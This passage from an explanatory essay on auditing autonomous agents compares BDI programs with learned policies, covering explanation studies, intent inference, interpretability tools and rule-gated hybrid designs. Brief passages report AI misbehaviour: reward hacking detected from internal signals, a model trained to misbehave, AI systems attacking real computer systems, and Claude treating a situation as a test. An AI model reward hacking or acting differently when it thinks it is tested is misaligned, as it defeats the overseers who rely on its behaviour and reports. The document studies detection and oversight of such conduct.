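A second passage in the paper swaps the two figures for full explanations, but they are the lowest in their column either way. People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind changed trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce trust.

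In side-by-side comparisons, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know.

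We can learn little about auditing from these results, because the systems in the study were trustworthy and the participants did not have to find a fault. A good explanation of a faulty system should reduce trust in it. In a more relevant study of automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff summarises, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but they did make people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

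All these experiments compare one kind of explanation with another, or with none. To show that BDI programs are easier to audit, researchers would have to put equivalent faults in a BDI program and a learned policy for the same task, then measure how many faults auditors find in each and how long they take. Until then, the case for BDI programs is based on how they work and on what model checkers have found in them.

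### Inferring intention from behaviour

An auditor can also investigate a learned policy's intent without looking inside it. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes this for deciding who is responsible when an autonomous system has caused harm. He models the situation as a Markov decision process and calculates two quantities he calls agency and the intention quotient.

A simple version of the idea goes as follows. Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian. At some moment before the collision, the most careful driving possible would have led to a collision with probability 0.1, and driving straight at the pedestrian would have done so with probability 0.9. The difference, 0.8, measures how much the outcome depended on the car. If the car's actual policy gave a probability of 0.8, its position between the two extremes is

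(0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.875.

A value near 1 means the car drove almost as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian, and a value near 0 means it did nearly all it could to avoid them. If the pedestrian had jumped out at the last moment, even the best driving might have left a 0.88 probability of a collision. The range would then be so narrow that we could infer little from the car's position in it. Cano Córdoba therefore generates similar hypothetical situations and examines how the agent would have behaved in them.

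This method works for both neural networks and BDI programs, and it does not depend on the symbols' names. But it needs a model of the road and the pedestrian with realistic probabilities, the kind of model that Dennis and colleagues tried to avoid. It may also be unable to separate accidents from deliberate harm. Unless the model also represents what the car could perceive, a car that drives on because its camera has failed gets the same score as one that detects the pedestrian and ignores them. With a BDI program, the log would record whether the car believed someone was in front of it.

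### Reading a network's internal activity

While processing text, a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a model to do this. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

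This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but in tests on three Claude models they became more informative as training went on. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the conversation gave clues to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could use the descriptions did better than those with other tools, and could succeed without access to the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

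Simpler tools detect one thing at a time. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability software, built detectors for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score in training or on a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that the detectors can pick it up as it happens.

After these results, the 2013 description of neural networks as simply opaque is out of date. But interpretability researchers have also lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from fully reverse-engineering networks to solving particular safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that can help with safety within 18 months. One of his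 reasons is that AI systems have done unwanted things, such as attacking real computer systems, and investigating such an incident often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. It is still uncertain how far auditors can rely on these tools. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

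For a decision that both kinds of system could make, a BDI program still gives the auditor firmer evidence. The interpreter determines where a belief is stored and what effect it has, so the auditor can look it up instead of estimating it. A model checker can cover every execution that its assumptions allow, while the tools for neural networks examine only the cases that somebody runs. But those tools can reveal things nobody wrote into the system, such as Claude treating a situation as a test. A BDI agent can have such a belief only if its programmer provided a symbol for it, which makes its beliefs easy to list but limits them to what the programmer thought of.

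### A learned model proposes and explicit rules decide

Engineers can combine the two approaches. Agiollo and Omicini classify the combinations by which part of the BDI agent uses learning, from forming beliefs to choosing actions. They also warn against dropping beliefs, goals and intentions altogether because a language model seems to work without them. They think this weakens the engineering of the whole system, though it may do little harm in simple systems.

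Nowaczyk proposes letting a generative model produce candidate beliefs and draft plans, but requiring the surrounding software to accept or reject them by explicit rules. In his hypothetical example, a vehicle's battery overheats. The model produces the hypothesis that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the cells, and a plan to run a simulation and reduce the vehicle's power if the risk is high. Other components check the hypothesis against known faults, check that the commands have the right form, and run the simulation. The software reduces the power only if all the checks succeed and the predicted risk exceeds a fixed limit. If a check fails, it alerts a person instead of acting. It also records every step so an auditor can replay the episode.

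Whether properties proved by a model checker still hold for an agent with a learned component depends on what that component is allowed to supply.

| The learned model supplies | What still holds | What no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| beliefs from a fixed list | properties checked for every combination of percepts | any proof that relied on perfect sensors |
| a choice among the existing plans | properties checked for every choice the language permits | properties that depend on taking the first plan that fits |
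| new plans | limits that a separate, fixed rule places on actions | properties of the old program, until somebody checks the new one |

The first case, where a learned model produces the percepts, is the most favourable. AJPF's random environment supplies every combination of the listed percepts, so the result is the same whether they come from a pressure gauge or a neural network. In the second case, where a learned model picks the plan, an AJPF check is not enough if it covered only Gwendolen's own way of choosing, but a CAN-Verify check covers every plan the model could pick.

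*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) outlines a design for the third case, though the design had not yet been implemented. In this design, a Mars rover compares the result of each action with the expected result. If moving between two points repeatedly fails or takes too long, a planner looks for another action with the same effect, such as a different route. If there is none, the rover learns a new description of what its actions do, and the planner repairs the plan. AJPF then checks the repaired program before the rover uses it.

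This check covers the new plan but not the learning, which Stringer and colleagues say nobody can currently verify directly. If the rover has learned a wrong description of its own movements, the plan may satisfy every requirement about the rover's beliefs and still fail. Checking can also be too slow. It took 12 hours to check one vehicle's decisions in the platoon, which is too long for a car in traffic, though a rover on Mars might be able to wait. For systems such as drones, where learning from failure is unsafe, Stringer and colleagues suggest a controlled stop may be best.

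A fixed rule can limit a learned model without any new check. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested this idea on a small language model that had to answer questions by looking up several facts in turn. Ordinary program code checked the model's steps and final answer, for example by testing whether the answer appeared in the retrieved text. Without these checks, the model answered none of ten attempts and kept going until it hit a limit. With them, it answered eight times out of ten and declined to answer twice. The study had only 47 runs and five questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

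The full design allows only a fixed number of rejections, so every run ends either with an answer that passed the checks or with a refusal that identifies the failed stage. This follows from the program code around the language model, so it holds whatever the model does and does not depend on the experiment. But an answer can pass the checks and still be wrong, since a check can confirm that a name appears in the retrieved text without confirming that it is the right name. Afoud and Wu do not claim to guarantee correct answers.

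The same limit applies to a BDI agent whose beliefs come from a language model. Suppose a fixed rule allows an aircraft to take off only if `runway_clear` is in its belief base. If the language model can add that belief after reading a radio message, the rule still holds in every execution, but it guarantees only that the model classified the runway as clear. Engineers can keep the stronger guarantee by making the rule test a different belief, such as `radar_clear`, that only the radar software can add. The language model can still propose a take-off, but the aircraft will take off only if the radar software has added that belief.
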